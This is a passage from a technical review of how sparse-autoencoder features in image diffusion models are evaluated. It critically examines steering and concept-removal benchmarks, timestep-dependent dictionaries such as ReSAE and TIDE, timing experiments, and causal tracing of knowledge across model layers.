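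Surkov and colleagues' measurements show a similar pattern in a U-Net. They amplified features and measured the average change in pixel colour, on a scale up to 765, in regions where the feature was active and regions where it was inactive. In the block up.0.1, raising the strength from 5 to 10 increased the change from 68.6 to 98.9 (44%) in active regions and from 21.9 to 34.7 (59%) in inactive ones. (Their table's heading lists the two regions in the opposite order from their discussion, which these figures follow.) In down.2.1, which affects composition, the change was almost as large in inactive regions (105.6) as in active ones (128.9).

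Comparing two features at one strength each can therefore give the wrong ranking. Suppose feature A raises a redness score by 30 with an LPIPS of 0.16 outside the dress, and feature B raises it by 25 with an LPIPS of 0.09. A may be the worse feature, or the researcher may have changed it more strongly. If A at a lower strength raises the score by 25 with an LPIPS of 0.07, A is better. To check, she can plot on-target effect against off-target change, with one point per strength, and compare the features at equal off-target change. The plot should include negative strengths, because subtracting a direction that represents redness should make a red dress less red. She should also report the share of images at each strength in which the dress is no longer recognisable.

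Each point should use one strength for all images. Choosing the best strength for each image can give a higher average than any single strength. Suppose a low strength gains 40 on one image and 10 on another, and a high strength gains 10 and 40. Either strength averages 25, but picking the better one for each image averages 40. The higher average is relevant only if the user can also try several strengths and pick the best image.

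### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, short for "representation-based image editing benchmark", to test transport. It uses prompt pairs from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark. The two prompts in a pair differ in one visual respect. In one pair, for example, both prompts describe a cute little animal with big eyes, but the animal is a bunny in one and a pig in the other. SDXL Turbo generates both images from the same noise. Grounded SAM2, a segmenter that accepts text prompts, then outlines the bunny in one image and the pig in the other.

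To choose features, Surkov and colleagues average each feature's activation over the positions inside each mask and over the timesteps. They then rank features by

$$\gamma_i=\frac{\bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{don}}}{\sum_j \bar z_j^{\,\mathrm{don}}}-\frac{\bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{rec}}}{\sum_j \bar z_j^{\,\mathrm{rec}}},$$

which is the feature's share of all activation in the donor's mask minus its share in the recipient's. The procedure adds the highest-ranked features and, in most kinds of edit, subtracts the lowest-ranked ones. Some edits need different masks. When the edit adds an object, the recipient has nothing to outline, so the donor's mask serves for both images. When it deletes an object, the comparison is between the object and the background of the same image.

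Surkov and colleagues vary both the number of features and the strength of the edit, then plot CLIP similarity to the edit prompt against LPIPS distance from the original image. On these curves, SAE features beat neurons and the dense difference in every kind of edit except deletion. The full curves make this result more convincing than a comparison at a single setting would.

In some images, the deletion result is explained by the object moving to another spot. An object detector would catch this failure more reliably than measuring the image's similarity to a prompt that doesn't mention the object.

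Both scores cover the whole image, so LPIPS counts the intended change together with any damage. When the task is to turn a bunny into a pig, a method gets a worse LPIPS score for changing the bunny more thoroughly. Computing LPIPS only outside the masks would separate the damage from the intended change. Some categories are also too small to detect modest differences. By the earlier sample-size formula, the 20 pairs for changes of pose give 80% power only for average differences of at least 0.63 standard deviations, and the 47 pairs for changes of style only for differences of at least 0.41.

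### D-Scope's steering benchmark

Xu and colleagues' benchmark tests a simpler intervention, which adds one decoder direction inside a mask. It has 100 target concepts, 20 in each of five categories: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). Each concept has five prompts that leave the attribute open and five that specify a competing one, such as a green dress that the edit should turn red.

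D-Scope picks the feature for which the patches that activate it most strongly best match a text query. For the query "red dress", direct retrieval uses the text unchanged, while contrastive retrieval first subtracts "dress", or the competing description if the prompt has one.

A segmenter, SAM 3, outlines the object in the unedited image $I^{(0)}$. The on-target score compares a crop $C_M$ around that outline before and after the edit:

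$$\Delta=S\big(C_M(I),q\big)-S\big(C_M(I^{(0)}),q\big),$$

where $S$ is the SigLIP 2 similarity to the query $q$. The off-target score is the average LPIPS outside the outline, leaving out a margin of 12 pixels.

The table compares the best single feature with two references. The first generates a new image from a rewritten prompt. The second, which Xu and colleagues call Oracle Dense, takes the mean activation in the rewritten-prompt image, subtracts the mean inside the region in the original image, and adds the resulting direction in the same way as a feature. SANA is the multi-step teacher of SANA-Sprint, and its row uses dictionaries trained on SANA-Sprint. All scores are multiplied by 1,000.

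| Model | Edit | Regional gain | LPIPS outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| SANA-Sprint | Dense difference | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| SANA-Sprint | Best single feature | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Rewritten prompt | 36.4 | 289.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Dense difference | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Best single feature | 22.6 | 54.3 |
| SANA | Rewritten prompt | 39.3 | 421.1 |
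| SANA | Dense difference | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| SANA | Best single feature | 30.0 | 242.0 |

At the strengths chosen, the best single feature on SANA-Sprint achieves 86% of the dense difference's gain but changes the rest of the image more. On Nitro, the feature achieves 78% of the gain and changes the rest of the image slightly less than the dense difference does.

"Best" here means the dictionary and retrieval method with the highest average gain, chosen after seeing the results. With contrastive retrieval, single features achieve on average 79% of the dense gain on SANA-Sprint, 69% on Nitro and 82% on SANA across all 15 dictionaries. These averages are better estimates of what someone training one new dictionary should expect. Colours and textures were easier to change than shapes and states, such as whether an umbrella is open.

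The SANA results also show why a reference method is useful. For one dictionary, moving from SANA-Sprint to SANA raised the LPIPS outside the region by 49%, from 157.3 to 234.5. It rose by the same percentage for the dense difference, the reference method. The extra change therefore probably comes from the multi-step model or from repeating the edit at every step, rather than from a poor match between the dictionary and the new model.

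### What the 86% does and does not establish

Several choices make this benchmark better than most before-and-after comparisons. The original and edited images share a prompt and noise, and the mask stays the same for every method and strength. Xu and colleagues choose the feature without looking at any edited image, then keep it fixed across strengths and seeds. They report preservation separately from the target score, so damage to the background is visible even when the target score is high.

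The method has weaknesses in how it chooses the edit strength and measures the gain. The same model, SigLIP 2, retrieves the feature, scores the edit and picks the best of ten strengths for each image. Neither the main results nor the benchmark's appendix includes a random direction for comparison, so we don't know how much one would gain under the same procedure.

If a random direction gains $r$, a fairer version of the 86% is

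$$\frac{33.4-r}{38.8-r}.$$

With $r=5$ this is 84%, and with $r=20$ it is 71%. The weakest SANA-Sprint configuration, which used direct retrieval from a dictionary with only 1,765 usable features, still gained 15.2. That is a rough estimate of what a poorly matched feature can achieve, and using it for $r$ gives 77%. The feature in that configuration isn't random, so the true baseline may be lower.

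The results provide some evidence that the choice of feature matters. Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons, and on SANA-Sprint it raised the average gain from 21.8 to 30.6. Both methods use the same dictionaries and choose from the same ten strengths, so neither the size of the change nor the selection of strengths explains the difference. SigLIP 2's scoring errors still could, because it both picks the feature and scores the result.

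The rewritten prompt, or "oracle", is not an upper limit on the score. On SANA-Sprint, the dense difference scores higher, even though its direction comes from images made with that prompt. One likely reason is that the dense edit gets ten attempts per image and the prompt gets one. Another is that a rewritten prompt can move the object out of the crop, which lowers its score even if the new object is perfect.

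The two scores also miss unwanted changes inside the mask. If an edit meant to turn a dress red also changes it from long and pleated to short and plain, the regional gain can still be high and the LPIPS outside the mask can still be low. For a colour edit, the researcher could also convert both images to greyscale and compute LPIPS inside the mask, which would pick up changes in the dress's shape and folds.

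The question could be settled for SANA-Sprint without new dictionaries by repeating the benchmark with random directions and mismatched features, choosing one strength on separate tuning concepts, and measuring colour changes by hue instead of with SigLIP 2.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

A feature can respond strongly to red fabric without producing red fabric when someone turns the feature up. The encoder determines when the feature is active, while the decoder direction determines what an edit adds to the activation. Xu and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason better retrieval didn't reliably reduce changes outside the target region. They select features by what activates them, but the changes outside the region depend on what those features add to the activation.

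Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) draw the same distinction for language models in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that selecting features by their effects on the output can improve steering.

Surkov and colleagues examined an image model's nine most active up.0.0 features for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue. Most had clear top examples, and six of the nine changed the image as expected. The other three did not, including one whose top examples show pavilions and one that is active on the right part of the image. Surkov and colleagues judged this by eye on a single prompt, so the result doesn't give a general rate, but it shows that clear top examples are not enough to predict what changing a feature will do.

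The researcher can look for features that produce red fabric by using gradients. Let $s$ be the average redness of the dress in the finished image and $g_p$ the gradient of $s$ with respect to the activation at patch $p$. For a small push of length $a$ along feature $i$, redness changes by about

$$a\sum_p M_p\,g_p^\top d_i.$$

One backward pass through a one-step model gives every $g_p$, and the dot products with all 18,432 decoder directions take little extra computation. The estimate holds only for small pushes, so she still has to test the best candidates at normal strengths and on new images.

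Another approach is to label features by their effects. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. They steered images with each candidate feature, then had a vision-language model name the differences between the original and steered images. The resulting labels include "elderly", "neon" and "desert".

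The validation by Olson and colleagues is weaker than it looks because it compares the same steered images with two different texts. Over 100 pairs of prompts and attributes, these images had a mean CLIP similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the attribute added. The difference is statistically significant, but an extra word might raise the similarity for unsteered images too, and Olson and colleagues don't report the similarity between the original images and the extended prompts. Steering also lowered similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, a loss four times as large as the 0.012 gain from adding the attribute to the text. Some loss is expected when the image changes, but without a preservation score we can't tell how much was necessary. They also found Stable Diffusion 3.5 substantially harder to steer, which they attribute to its three text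 encoders.

### Comparing features with simpler methods

Even if changing a feature has the right effect, a simpler method may work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering methods with prompting and other simple baselines in language models. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the SAE methods did worse.

The closest evidence for image models is mixed. SAE features beat the dense difference on most of RIEBench, but in D-Scope the dense difference gained more than single features did. The two results are compatible because RIEBench transports many features and compares whole curves, while D-Scope uses one feature at the strength with the highest gain. D-Scope also computes its dense direction from the same image pair it edits, which gives that direction an advantage. A direction averaged over many other pairs of red and grey dresses would more closely match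 the simple baselines in language models.

On SANA-Sprint, rewriting the prompt produced a larger gain than steering the best single feature, but it changed the rest of the image more than twice as much. Steering is therefore useful mainly for someone who wants to keep the rest of the image the same, including the person and the room.

The prompt baseline is especially important when the intervention acts on the prompt's own representation. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) gave each concept in a list its own part of a sparse code for Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompt embeddings. Swapping brown hair for blond worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 6%. But changing one word in the prompt might work just as often. They acknowledge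 that their edits sometimes changed other parts of the image, and they report only the success rate for the hair test.

*CASL* (2026), which steers diffusion models with sparse features aligned to chosen concepts, compares its edits with those of five existing methods. The table shows two of those methods on images of churches. Each cell gives the CLIP score (higher is better), then LPIPS (lower is better).

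| Concept | Reconstruction, no edit | Slider | SwiftEdit | CASL-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gothic | 0.103 / 0.184 | 0.167 / 0.256 | 0.184 / 0.315 | 0.172 / 0.247 |
| Red brick | 0.118 / 0.198 | 0.183 / 0.276 | 0.211 / 0.327 | 0.203 / 0.251 |
| Snowy | 0.132 / 0.213 | 0.189 / 0.284 | 0.226 / 0.341 | 0.209 / 0.258 |
| Wooden | 0.111 / 0.191 | 0.174 / 0.268 | 0.198 / 0.316 | 0.218 / 0.244 |

CASL-Steer has the lowest LPIPS of the six editing methods for every concept. Its CLIP score is higher than Slider's for every concept, but lower than SwiftEdit's for three of the four. Each method has only one pair of scores per concept, so we can't tell whether SwiftEdit would still have the higher CLIP score if it changed the image as little as CASL-Steer does.

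In the reconstruction column, the image for the Gothic edit already has an LPIPS of 0.184 before any concept changes, compared with 0.247 after the CASL edit. LPIPS distances aren't additive, but much of the measured change may come from reconstruction rather than steering. Reporting LPIPS only for the edited image would attribute all of the change to the edit.

### Removing a concept

Concept removal tests whether turning a feature down makes a concept disappear while everything else stays. It therefore needs at least two scores, one for removal and one for retention.

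Xu and colleagues' style experiment adapts its method from *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which removes concepts from diffusion models with SAE features, and its scores from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects. It selects one feature per style with nearly the same formula as RIEBench, comparing the feature's share of activation in the target style with its share in the other nine. Where the feature's activation $z$ exceeds a threshold, the edit replaces it with

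$$z'=-\bar z\,z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the feature's mean activation on the target style. This is much stronger than ablation if $\bar z$ is large. With $\bar z=3$, an activation of 4 becomes $-12$.

The removal score is the share of target-style images that a classifier no longer recognises as that style. Retention is the classifier's accuracy on the other nine styles under the same edit. A third score is object-recognition accuracy on images without a style. The table shows selected dictionaries, with values in per cent.

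| Model | SAE | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Removed by mismatched edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | L1, uncentred | 89.0 | 52.6 | 57.8 | 49.5 |
| SANA-Sprint | TopK, uncentred | 53.8 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 3.5 |
| SANA-Sprint | JumpReLU, LayerNorm | 89.2 | 78.7 | 84.2 | 21.5 |
| SANA-Sprint | JumpReLU, single scale | 24.0 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 3.2 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | JumpReLU, LayerNorm | 86.0 | 50.8 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
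| Nitro-1-PixArt | JumpReLU, mean-centred | 44.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 1.2 |

In the first row, the edit removes 89.0% of the target style, but it also makes nearly half of the other images unrecognisable as their own styles, and an edit meant for a different style removes 49.5%. Xu and colleagues therefore choose the dictionary with the most removal among those that keep at least 90% on both retention scores, which gives the 53.8% and 44.0% reported earlier. They chose it using the same images they report results on, so new images would probably give somewhat lower values.

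Differences between these dictionaries may partly reflect the strength of the edit. The multiplier $-\bar z$ depends on the scale of the SAE's feature activations. The SAE's input vectors are about 34 times as long under Xu and colleagues' LayerNorm setting as when they are divided by a single scale, so the feature activations and multipliers should be much larger too. In all six matched pairs, the LayerNorm dictionary removed more of the target style and kept less of the others, as a stronger edit would. Plotting each dictionary's results over a range of multipliers would show whether any of them separates styles better.

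The results for single styles support the earlier suspicion that the mismatched edit changed almost nothing. For all ten styles, the edit's "removal" rate with the two chosen dictionaries exactly equals the share of unedited images that the classifier failed to recognise.

The classifier's errors matter because the removal score counts every unrecognised image as a success. UnlearnCanvas's released classifier recognised only 9.9% of styles in one set of unedited SANA-Sprint images, so the removal score would have been about 90% before anyone changed a feature. Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers for this reason. Even when a good classifier no longer recognises a style, traces of it may remain visible.

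An average over styles can also be misleading. On SANA-Sprint, the chosen dictionary removed Mosaic, Pencil Drawing and Van Gogh from every image, but Neon Lines from only 2.5% and Pop Art from 5%. The standard deviation across the ten styles is 43 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 84% for the average over similar styles. On Nitro, the removal rate was 90% for Neon Lines but 32.5% for Mosaic. A researcher who needs to remove a particular style therefore has to test it in her own model.

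## Testing when a feature acts during denoising

If adding the "red fabric" feature at every step turns the dress red, the researcher still doesn't know when the model sets the colour. To claim that the feature sets it in the middle steps, she has to check that the feature means the same thing throughout denoising, then show that it affects the colour more in those steps than in others.

### One feature at many timesteps

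A feature can respond to different things at different timesteps because the activations can change even where the image stays the same. Suppose a "red fabric" feature has an encoder weight of 0.1 on a channel whose mean rises from 0 at the first step to 40 at the last. At the last step, that channel adds 4 to the feature's input at every patch, so a feature that was active only on red fabric may also be active on walls and faces. The feature's effect can also change, because the gates, scales and shifts in a DiT's later layers depend on the timestep.

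The set of features that represents a concept may also change. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary on four blocks of SDXL, a U-Net model, over all 50 steps. They ranked the features for each concept at every step and compared the top five with those at the first step. In one block, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. Some of this change could be random variation, because in a separate test on the top ten features, changing only the random seed gave an overlap of 0.525.

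Tinaz and colleagues report that features become purer as denoising proceeds. They measured how close the object names assigned to a feature are to the average of those names, and the score rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.639 in the middle and 0.664 at the end. But this score depends on how many names a feature has. For $k$ unrelated names with an average similarity of $c_0$, it is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c_0}{k}}.$$

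With $c_0=0.1$, a feature with four names scores 0.57 and one with three scores 0.63, so later features could seem purer just because they have fewer names. Comparing features with the same number of names would remove this effect.

### Four ways to build a dictionary over time

| Design | Examples | Can she follow one feature over time? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per timestep | Tinaz and colleagues | Only by matching features between dictionaries | Wrong matches |
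| One shared dictionary | Surkov and colleagues | Yes, with the same decoder direction at every step | A poor fit at some steps |
| A shared dictionary that receives the timestep | Huang and colleagues, Mazur and colleagues, Lei and Yao | Yes, with the same decoder direction at every step | Activations that change only because the timestep does |
| One dictionary for whole trajectories | Yeung and colleagues | Yes, with a separate direction for each step | Features spread over many steps |

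In TIDE, Huang and colleagues scale and shift each activation before encoding it:

$$x_{\mathrm{mod}}=x\odot(1+s_t)+m_t.$$

The vectors $s_t$ and $m_t$ depend on the timestep, and their starting values come from the diffusion transformer's adaptive normalisation. They can compensate for drifting channels like the one in the example. Using them lowered the squared error on held-out data by about 17% compared with a plain SAE.

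An encoder conditioned on the timestep can give different feature values for the same activation at two timesteps, which complicates claims about timing. Huang and colleagues saw abrupt changes in their sparse features at the step where contours form, and they take this as support for coarse-to-fine generation. Conditioning could also produce such changes. A simple control is to encode one fixed activation with every timestep in turn. Any change in the features then comes from the conditioning, not the image.

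The benefit of conditioning may also be small. Lei and Yao retrained their dictionary without conditioning and measured how much a concept's top ten features overlapped between time windows. The overlap fell only from 0.735 to 0.720, or about a tenth of one feature out of ten.

A dictionary for whole trajectories can't encode any activations until the full run has finished, so a researcher can't use it to decide on an edit halfway through generation.

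### Training on what changes between steps

Yeung and colleagues built the trajectory design for the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each image position, they join the 1,280 activations from each of six timesteps into one vector of 7,680 numbers. A single sparse code describes this vector, and each feature has a decoder direction for every timestep.

Neighbouring activations are so similar that an SAE trained on the joined vectors spends many of its features on content carried over from earlier steps. The method that Yeung and colleagues propose, ReSAE, keeps the first activation $a_0$ but replaces each later one with the part that a linear model can't predict from the activation before it:

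$$r_i=a_i-(W_i a_{i-1}+b_i).$$

If red fabric enters between the second and third timesteps and then stays, it appears once in the residuals $r_i$ but in every later activation. Running a feature's decoder entries $u_i$ through the linear model recovers what the feature writes at each step, with $\phi_0=u_0$ and $\phi_i=W_i\phi_{i-1}+u_i$.

They also prove that training on residuals is equivalent to training on the original trajectory with a different measure of error. A case with two timesteps and one channel shows why this matters. Suppose both activations have variance 1 and the linear model predicts the second as 0.8 times the first, so the unpredicted part has variance 0.36. For reconstruction errors $e_0$ and $e_1$, the two measures are

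$$E_{\mathrm{raw}}=e_0^2+e_1^2,\qquad E_{\mathrm{res}}=e_0^2+\frac{(e_1-0.8\,e_0)^2}{0.36}.$$

Raw error and residual error can rank the same two reconstructions differently. Suppose one reconstruction has errors of 0.5 and 0.4 at two steps because it makes one mistake and carries it forward. Its raw error is 0.41 and its residual error is 0.25. The other has smaller errors, 0.3 and −0.3, but gets the change between the steps wrong. Its raw error is lower, at 0.18, and its residual error is higher, at 0.90.

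The same happens with the trained dictionaries. Both have 3,840 features, of which 50 are active on an average trajectory.

| SAE | EV of activations | EV of residuals |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Raw-trajectory SAE | 0.58 | 0.18 |

Each SAE scores higher on the measure it was trained to improve, so these scores can't show which has the better features. Which column to use depends on whether a researcher wants to know what is present at each step (the first) or what enters at each step (the second). The residual scores also include the first activation, which isn't a change between timesteps. Averaging only the five transitions gives about 0.28 for ReSAE and 0.12 for the raw-trajectory SAE.

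Evaluators also choose whether the reconstruction may use the true previous activation. If it may, the raw-trajectory SAE raises the share of variance explained at later timesteps from the linear model's 0.67 to 0.72, and ReSAE raises it to 0.76. ReSAE then scores higher than the raw-trajectory SAE on the activations as well, because its errors from earlier timesteps no longer build up.

Yeung and colleagues measured when each feature acts. The temporal profile $\rho_{k,i}$ is the size of the change in feature $k$'s direction at transition $i$ beyond what the linear model predicts, scaled so that features are comparable. For 64% of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of the squared profile falls at a single transition, compared with 4% for the raw-trajectory SAE. Profiles based on simple differences between timesteps give 59% and 37%. ReSAE's features are more concentrated in time by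 both measures, but much of the gap in the first comes from measuring features in ReSAE's own coordinates.

### Planting a change at a known step

A concentrated profile could still point to the wrong step. To test this, Yeung and colleagues introduced changes at known times. They used 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, after excluding six whose edited object was too small to mark on the 8×8 grid. For each pair, they generated one image from the first prompt and four more from the same noise, switching to the second prompt at step 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50. This gave 1,160 test cases.

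They encoded the original and switched runs with the same dictionary, subtracted one code from the other, and averaged the difference over the edited object. To estimate the time of the switch, they took the set $S$ of the five features whose average activation changed most and added up their profiles, weighted by the change $\Delta h_k$:

$$E_i=\sum_{k\in S}|\Delta h_k|\,\rho_{k,i}.$$

The estimate is the first transition where $E_i$ reaches half of its maximum. This involves no training on the switched images.

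ReSAE's estimate was correct in 60% of cases, with a 95% interval from 57% to 63%. The raw-trajectory SAE was correct in 25%, which is chance for four possible times, because it assigned 98–99% of switches to the first transition. In a check that used the second prompt from the start, ReSAE assigned 260 of 290 runs to the first transition. This check is useful only alongside the main result, because a method that always chose the first transition would get a perfect score on it.

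In the analysis that Yeung and colleagues specified in advance, ReSAE's accuracy was 0.36 rather than 0.60, and the raw-trajectory SAE's was 0.25. That analysis weighted five features by their contribution to a trained classifier and took the highest point of the combined profile. Across the eight variants they report, ReSAE's accuracy ranges from 0.33 to 0.60 and the raw-trajectory SAE's from 0.25 to 0.30. ReSAE's lead is therefore well supported, but its size depends on which variant is used.

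### Separating the size of a change from its pattern

An early switch changes the picture more than a late one, so the total size of the code change can reveal the switch time even if the features contain no other information about it. For ReSAE, the median size fell from 20.3 for the earliest switch to 6.0 for the latest. To remove this information, Yeung and colleagues divided each code change by its length. Changes of (6, 2) and (3, 1) in two features then become identical, and only the pattern across features remains. They trained linear classifiers to predict the switch time with and without this step, and tested them on unseen prompt pairs.

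They repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, switching the class label at one of three steps for 500 pairs of ImageNet classes. Here they compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE, which has about the same number of parameters and active features. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on both models.

| Input to the classifier | SD 1.5, ReSAE | SD 1.5, raw-trajectory SAE | DiT-XL/2, ReSAE | DiT-XL/2, TIDE-style SAE |
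|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| All features | 0.446 | 0.312 | 0.802 | 0.509 |
| All features, size removed | 0.545 | 0.266 | 0.805 | 0.536 |
| Five features | 0.396 | 0.332 | 0.622 | 0.541 |
| Five features, size removed | 0.391 | 0.283 | 0.605 | 0.627 |
| Size alone | 0.365 | 0.406 | 0.854 | 0.901 |

On Stable Diffusion, removing the size lowers the raw-trajectory SAE's accuracy to about chance but raises ReSAE's. The pattern of ReSAE's features therefore contains information about timing.

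On DiT-XL/2, the comparison specified in advance used five features, and ReSAE scored 0.62 against 0.54 for the other method. With size removed, there was no clear difference between the two (95% interval for the difference: −0.053 to +0.009). Size alone was more accurate than any classifier that used the features. Reports of this test should include the "size alone" row, because without it the 0.62 looks much more impressive than it is.

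ReSAE keeps a large lead on DiT-XL/2 when the classifier can use all the features, but the classifiers have a problem with dictionaries that encode each timestep separately. With the same noise and a deterministic sampler, the original and switched runs are identical until the switch. Such a dictionary therefore gives both runs exactly the same features up to that point, and the first timestep with any difference shows when the switch happened. A linear classifier can miss this because a feature may rise in one pair of runs and fall in another, and the two changes cancel in training. Using absolute differences would avoid the cancellation.

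This affects the comparison of dictionary designs on Stable Diffusion. A shared dictionary scored 0.35 with all features, and separate dictionaries trained on each timestep's residuals scored 0.63. The simple rule should get nearly every case right with either design, so the low scores reflect the classifier and don't show that the information is missing. The test is more informative about trajectory dictionaries, where one code mixes all the timesteps and the researcher has to rely on the features' profiles. The researcher would need those profiles to study two ordinary prompts, whose runs differ from the first step onward.

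### What a correct time leaves open

The planted-change test shows when a code changes, but not what the changed features mean. Yeung and colleagues tried to use five features to predict which of nine kinds of edit had occurred. The average AUROC was 0.513 for ReSAE and 0.547 for the raw-trajectory SAE, where 0.5 is chance. Five features were enough to estimate the time of many changes, but they were barely better than chance for predicting whether a change was to a colour, a pose or a background.

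The test also can't show that the features caused anything. The experimenters caused the change by switching the prompt, and a feature may only respond to that change. This is especially likely when the switch comes late. For switches at step 39, the 90th percentile of LPIPS inside the edited region was only 0.04, compared with 0.63 for switches at step 9. A feature can therefore activate at the right time for a change that nobody would notice in the picture.

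Better timing also did not clearly improve steering. Yeung and colleagues steered images with several dictionaries and compared the gain in CLIP similarity at an equal LPIPS distance of 0.15. ReSAE gained 0.184 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.304), and an edit with no dictionary gained 0.139 (0.018 to 0.259). The intervals overlap widely, and they conclude that this comparison doesn't distinguish the designs.

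### Editing at one stage only

To find out when a feature affects the image, researchers have to change it in some denoising steps and leave it alone in the others. Tinaz and colleagues did this in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They divided denoising, where time runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), into an early stage (1.0 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a final stage (0.2 to 0). They had three dictionaries, from the first, middle and last steps, and used the matching one for each stage.

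For composition, they tried to move an object into a chosen quarter of the image by adding the object's features there and subtracting them everywhere else. They tested ten objects, such as a bee and a book. An edit counted as a success if the centre of the object's heat map, made with the segmentation model CLIPSeg, was in the chosen quarter. For style, they added a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings at every position, using 1,000 prompts. A style edit counted as a success if the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's object names increased by any amount.

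| Stage | Object in chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Mean rise in similarity | LPIPS from unedited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(Their discussion swaps the early and final success rates for style. These figures follow their detailed results.)

Chance is 0.25 for composition, so only the early edits clearly worked. For style, an edit that changed the similarity at random would succeed about half the time, so 0.69 and 0.78 are much weaker results than they look. The size of the rise in similarity is a better guide, and it is about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the model settles composition early and style in the middle, and that only small textures can still change at the end.

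The composition edits used a strength setting of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the middle-stage edits may have failed partly because they were weaker. They already caused visible distortions, which suggests that stronger edits wouldn't have helped much, but only measuring success over a range of strengths at each stage would settle this. The success measure also doesn't check that the object is still recognisable.

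For style, strength is less of a concern, because the settings were similar (8, 10 and 10) and Tinaz and colleagues show examples over a wide range of strengths. The choice of features is a bigger problem. They selected the three style features partly by inspecting images at the middle timestep, then found the nearest match at the other timesteps by comparing object names. Features with similar object names may not represent the same style, so the early edits may have failed because of a bad match. Selecting the features separately at each timestep by the same rule would be fairer.

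### Late starts and short windows

Experiments with prompts seem to contradict the result for style. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started with a plain prompt, added a concept at a chosen step and kept it until the end. A vision-language model then judged whether the concept appeared in the finished image. They repeated this for about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models, including PixArt-alpha, SD3.5 and FLUX.1[dev].

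They found that style, weather, season and colour have to enter the prompt early, while age and gender can wait until about the middle and accessories can often wait longer. Concepts had to enter earlier in SD3.5 and FLUX than in the other models. The timing also depends on context, since SDXL could add a baby later at a playground than at a bus stop. Testing when a model settles "age" therefore requires prompts from several contexts.

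The two results on style are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Sammani and colleagues measure how late a prompt switch can come and still work, while Tinaz and colleagues measure the effect of intervening only within a limited window. A prompt switched early stays in place through the middle steps too. If the model produces style only in the middle stage but needs that whole stage to do it, any switch after the stage begins would come too late, and a prompt experiment would show that style "locks in early". To distinguish when a concept acts from when it must be introduced, a researcher can add it to the prompt for a few steps and then remove it.

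To test when the "red fabric" feature acts, she can first switch "grey dress" to "red dress" in the prompt at several steps, and pick a step early enough that most dresses still turn red. She then repeats those runs, ablating the feature in a different five-step window after the switch each time. If the dress still turns red whichever window she chooses, the feature may only register the colour, or other features may be able to replace it. If ablating the feature stops the dress turning red in only one window, and ablating a mismatched feature of similar size in that window leaves the dress red, she has good evidence that the feature acts there.

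The windows need equal numbers of steps. She should also report how much of the activation each ablation removes, because ablating a feature in a window where it is hardly active can't have much effect. With four-step generation on FLUX.1[schnell], she can test at most four separate windows, and with one-step generation on SANA-Sprint, she can't test timing at all.

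## Testing localisation and circuit claims

Once the researcher knows that her "red fabric" feature affects the dress, she may want to claim that the model handles red fabric in particular layers, or that a circuit, a set of connected components, turns the words "red dress" into red patches. Either claim implies that the rest of the network matters little, so she has to test that too.

### Causal tracing

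Causal tracing corrupts a model's output and then tests which layers can restore it, one at a time. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from language models to Stable Diffusion. They generate an image normally, then generate it again with noise added to the embedding of the important word, such as "Van Gogh", so that the image loses the style. They then repeat the corrupted run with one layer's activations copied from the normal run at every denoising step. If the style returns, they call that layer causal for the style.

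Each image's score is its CLIP similarity to the original caption. If the clean image scores 0.30, the corrupted one 0.20 and the restored one 0.24, the layer has an indirect effect of 0.04, or 40% of the drop caused by the corruption.

Basu and colleagues found that causal layers were spread across the U-Net's 70 layers and differed by attribute. The U-Net's first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, actions or colour. The text encoder had only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject.

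*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) repeated the tracing on other models. In SDXL, only 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal. Neither SDXL nor DeepFloyd had the single causal state in the text encoder, and the paper concludes that this state arises only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder and no other. FLUX and SD3.5 don't meet that condition, so we have no reason to expect the state in them.

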